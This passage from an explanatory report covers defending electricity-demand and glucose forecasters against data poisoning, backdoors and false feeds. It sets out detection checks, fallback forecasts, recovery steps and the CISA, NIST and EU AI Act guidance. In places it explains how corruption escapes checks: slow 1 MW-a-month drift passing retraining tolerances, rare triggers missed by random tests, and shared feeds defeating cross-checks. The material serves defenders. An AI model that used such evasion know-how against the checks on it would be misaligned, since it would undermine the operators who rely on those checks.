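A second forecast lets staff check for corruption before they act on the main one. Suppose the errors of the utility's main forecaster have a standard deviation of 40 MW and those of a simpler one have a standard deviation of 50 MW. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of √(40² + 50²), or about 64 MW. Two sound forecasts would differ by more than 60 MW on about one day in three, so a 60 MW corruption wouldn't stand out on any single day. The utility can also keep a running sum of the daily differences, but corruption will take longer to show up in it than in a running sum of residuals.

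Two forecasters that share a weather feed will disagree less. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

√(40² + 50² − 2 × 0.8 × 40 × 50) = 30 MW

Comparing the two forecasts is a better test for tampering with one model's weights, but it can miss a false feed that both models share. If the shared feed falsely reports 27 °C, both forecasts fall by roughly 60 MW and the difference between them hardly changes. A second forecaster chosen because it usually agrees with the first may be the one least able to expose a false feed.

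A malicious release of one library, such as `lightning`, can corrupt two forecasters that both import it, even if they use different weather vendors. The forecasters may also share a training archive, a server or an account that can edit both models. An operator can find these overlaps by listing each forecaster's data sources, libraries, machines and accounts and comparing the lists. The lists must include indirect dependencies and the services from which vendors buy their data.

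Separate feeds don't make the errors fully independent either. When a cold front arrives early, every weather vendor can be wrong at once, and two forecasts that are wrong for that reason will still agree.

### Replaying fixed cases

Rerunning saved inputs, described earlier as a check for altered library code, is the quickest of these tests because it doesn't need an actual outcome or a second model. It can't detect a false live feed, and a model that was already corrupt when staff saved the expected answers will pass.

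Random test cases are unlikely to contain a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four offsets, each a whole number of megawatts between −10 and +10. There are 21⁴ = 194,481 such sequences, so a test of 1,000 different ones has about a 0.5% chance of including the trigger. The chance is higher if the model also responds to similar sequences, and lower if the trigger has to appear in several series at once.

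Tests can miss slow drift when a model is retrained on a schedule, because the expected answers change a little each time and staff have to accept small differences. If they allow up to 5 MW between one month's model and the next, an attacker could lower the forecast for 30 °C by 1 MW a month, from 1,240 to 1,228 MW over a year, without failing a test. Comparing each model with a fixed reference from a year ago would expose the fall. Staff would then have to find out whether someone had altered the data or customers had bought more efficient air conditioners.

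### Limits and fallback forecasts

Staff still need a forecast to base decisions on when a check fails. The serving software should first reject impossible forecasts, which for the example utility might be anything below 900 MW or above 1,500 MW. This would catch the absurd values that most damaging bit flips produce, but it would accept 1,180 MW on a 30 °C day. A limit based on recent demand is stricter. If today's peak was 1,240 MW and tomorrow's weather looks similar, staff could check any forecast that differs from that peak by more than 50 MW.

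The software should not simply cut an impossible forecast down to the limit. A forecast of 32,768 MW is obviously wrong, but if the software replaced it with the limit of 1,500 MW, control-room operators might believe the new number.

Instead, it should switch to a fallback forecast, a simpler one that the operator maintains separately. The utility could average demand on the last five weekdays with similar weather, taking the expected temperature from a second vendor and past demand from its substation meter. A short program can do this without a machine-learning library. The program should run every day, even when nobody needs it, so that staff find out if it breaks and know how accurate its forecasts are.

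The fallback's accuracy determines how much extra reserve the utility needs when using it. The utility's 50 MW of reserve is 1.25 times the standard deviation of its hot-day forecast errors, enough to cover the shortfall on about 89% of hot days. If the fallback's errors had a standard deviation of 50 MW, the utility would need 62.5 MW of reserve for the same protection.

Some researchers try to build a main forecaster that stays accurate during an attack. Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues combined an autoencoder with two other kinds of neural network and tested the model on data from the electricity network of Tabriz, Iran (*Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning*, 2022). They report that it was more accurate than other methods, both with ordinary noise and under a stealthy attack. A model like this could reduce how often an operator needs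 the fallback, but the operator would still need one because malware can alter a robust model's weights as easily as any other model's.

Insulin dosing has no equivalent of extra reserve. If a glucose forecast may be corrupted, the app could stop recommending doses, prompt the patient for a finger-prick reading and refer them to their usual treatment plan. Switching to another algorithm that reads the same sensor would not be safe.

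### Authority to override

Someone on shift needs the authority to reject the forecast without waiting for a manager or the software's vendor. New England's first forecast is due by 5:30 a.m., so a decision that needs a meeting would come too late. The controls for switching to the fallback must also work when the connection to the vendor is down.

People will override forecasts badly if they have stopped practising. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. An attacker with a stolen staff account could use the override to replace a sound forecast. The software should therefore record each override, and a second person should review it soon afterwards.

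### The order of recovery

Once staff suspect an attack, the order of the work matters, because some repairs destroy evidence and others are useless if the attacker still has access.

1. Isolate the forecaster. Staff move decisions to the fallback, disconnect the suspect machines from the network and stop scheduled retraining, so that false records can't enter another model. They leave the machines switched on if it is safe, because a restart can erase traces from memory.
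2. Keep the evidence. They copy the memory, logs, weights, installed packages, container images and inputs as received, record a hash of each copy, and store everything where the suspect accounts can't change it. They also stop the automatic deletion of old logs and backups.
3. Replace the credentials. They do this from a clean machine and cancel all the old ones together, not in stages as Trivy's owner did.
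4. Rebuild the software on new or wiped machines. Restoring an old disk image could bring the malware back, and so could a lock file written during the attack. Staff should therefore check every version against warnings published since.
5. Find the last data and weights they can trust.
6. Retrain on the trusted data, starting from new weights if any doubt remains about the old ones. A method such as TimeGuard may limit the effect of false records that staff have missed.
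7. Test the new model before it influences any decision.

As the last step, the utility can run the new model alongside the fallback for a while without acting on the new model's forecasts. A 12 MW bias takes about 45 hot days to stand out from the utility's ordinary errors. Phasing in the new model limits the risk, because if it has a quarter of the weight in a blended forecast, a 60 MW error in it moves the blend by 15 MW.

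Recovery from a false weather feed can take much less time if staff are confident that the attacker did nothing else and that no model has trained on the false readings. No recovery plan can retrieve private records that have leaked, for instance in the weights of a published model.

### Finding the last trusted point

The fifth step is usually the hardest because the date of the alarm is a poor guide to when the corruption began. With a threshold of 160 MW, a 12 MW bias takes 60 hot days on average to set off the alarm, so the false records could go back three summers. The login records from that time may have expired, or the intruder may have edited them. If a weather vendor supplied the false data, the operator's own logs will show only normal deliveries.

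Backups made after a data archive is poisoned also contain the false records, because a backup program copies whatever is in the archive. The false records then influence each model retrained on the archive, and the operator saves those models too.

The utility can find when the forecasts began to change by replaying the 30 °C case on each monthly model it has kept. If the forecasts, from oldest model to newest, are 1,240, 1,240, 1,236, 1,232 and 1,228 MW, the change began with the third model, and the records responsible must be at least as old as that model. This test would not date a backdoor, because every model would forecast 1,240 MW when the trigger was absent.

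An operator can make the search easier by calculating a hash of each day's new records as they arrive and keeping the hashes in storage that nobody can rewrite. Staff can then show which records have changed since. They also need a log of legitimate corrections, because utilities often revise meter readings later. The hashes can't show that a reading was true when it arrived, so staff still need an independent source, such as billing records, to compare it with.

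Going back further than necessary can also cause forecast errors. Suppose new air conditioners have really raised the utility's slope from 20 to 21 since the last model everyone trusts. At 30 °C, the old model's forecast would be 12 MW too low, the same error the poisoning caused. The utility would do better to keep the old data and rebuild the recent records from its substation meter and bills, leaving out any period it can't confirm.

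### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

The December 2025 guidance is the closest official advice on this topic. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA wrote it with Australia's ASD, the NSA, the FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly about machine learning and language models, but the agencies say operators can also apply it to simpler statistical models.

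They first ask whether an operator needs AI or whether an established method would do. If the operator adopts AI, they want it to control who can read and change its data. They also want vendors to disclose where their products use AI, supply a software bill of materials and let the operator switch AI features off. Data should flow from the control network to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the network.

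Much of the rest concerns detection and fallback. The agencies ask operators to:

- log the AI system's inputs and outputs
- define a known good state, so that staff know when to restore from a backup
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems
- keep a person involved in critical decisions
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI system after a failure or an attack

They are especially wary of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

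The advice is sound but leaves the difficult parts to the operator. The agencies' worked example, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, uses statistical process control to find outlying predictions. The same kind of check on a demand forecaster would accept 1,180 MW because that is a normal value for a summer afternoon. The agencies recommend restoring from a known good state but don't explain how to establish one after months of slow poisoning. They also advise operators to keep updating models with new data, which is how false readings get into a forecaster that retrains often. Operators who do this should check new readings against an independent source before training on them.

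The document states that all actions under it are voluntary and that it doesn't override existing legal obligations, so a utility must still meet any reliability and security rules that already apply to it.

### NIST's unfinished drafts

The US standards agency, NIST, is working on two more detailed documents. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025 and was open for comments until 30 January 2026. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A forecaster's operator would mostly need the part on securing AI systems.

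The profile is not final. NIST held a workshop in January and online sessions in April and May, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says the January discussions will inform the next draft. NIST staff are still reviewing comments, according to the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The roadmap from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists another public draft and a third workshop before the final version.

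The page's new name comes from the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Agencies need not alter earlier documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The draft therefore keeps its old title, and an operator looking for it may need to search under both names.

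The second document is a control overlay for predictive AI. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular use. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned a public draft of this overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). On 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed only the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the whole series of overlays in 2027 if it has the resources.

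The outline's two use cases are screening job applicants and predicting equipment failures from sensor data, the second of which is fairly close to demand forecasting. The outline has advice on 11 sample controls. One would give the training pipeline and the serving program separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs. Another would include libraries, data pipelines and the model's configuration in the operator's record of approved settings. But the controls that matter most for recovery, such as fail-safe procedures, provenance and accepting inputs only from trusted sources, appear only as names on a list of candidates.

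NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software, which supports the case for putting ordinary security first. NIST also says organisations are not required to use the overlay.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some of this will be law in the European Union under Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A developer could presumably state an average error, which would reveal little about accuracy on the hottest afternoons of the year.

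The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article separately requires developers to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning, false inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

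*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers often define robustness more broadly, to cover unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them. This is closer to an operator's position in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether a run of low forecasts comes from a broken thermometer or one that an attacker has tampered with.

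The table compares the three texts on the measures described above.

| Measure | 2025 guidance (voluntary) | NIST outline (optional, unfinished) | Article 15 (law for high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting corruption | Log inputs and outputs, look for anomalies | Monitor automatically for poisoning and false inputs | Measures to detect attacks, where appropriate |
| Fallback | Return to non-AI or manual operation | Fail-safe procedures, named only | Backup or fail-safe plans, as an option |
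| Recovery | Known good state, backups, an incident plan | Record of approved settings, including data pipelines | Measures to respond to and resolve attacks, where appropriate |
| Independent inputs | Check output against other sensors | Trusted sources, named only | Not specified |

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a recital (an explanatory passage accompanying the Act) describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something looks abnormal. Stopping a demand forecaster would be safe only if another forecast was ready.

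### Which forecasters count as high-risk, and from when

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body to assess it. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, unless it poses no significant risk of harm.

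A glucose forecaster that recommends insulin doses would probably qualify by the first route, because that route covers medical devices, and dosing software generally needs outside assessment. Its developer's exact duties could still change, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the Commission limit some requirements where product-specific law already gives equivalent protection.

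Electricity supply is on the Annex III list, along with water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The list covers only AI intended as a safety component. According to the amending law, the system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or better performance don't count. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the test in the Commission's draft guidelines as narrow.

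On that reading, a forecaster sold to schedule power stations at the lowest cost is probably not high-risk, even though a false forecast from it could leave customers without power. One sold to warn of dangerous overloads might be high-risk. A general weather model seems even further from the definition, although many utilities depend on one. These classifications are inferences from the text. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are themselves not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

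The duties have also been postponed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

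Article 15 will probably apply from December 2027 to a grid forecaster used as a safety component, and it will apply from August 2028 to a dosing product. Until then, it is only a guide to what regulators will expect, though medical-device law and other security rules continue to apply. A utility whose forecaster is not defined as high-risk will have no duty under Article 15 even after those dates, so whether it keeps a separate fallback will depend on other rules and its own judgement.
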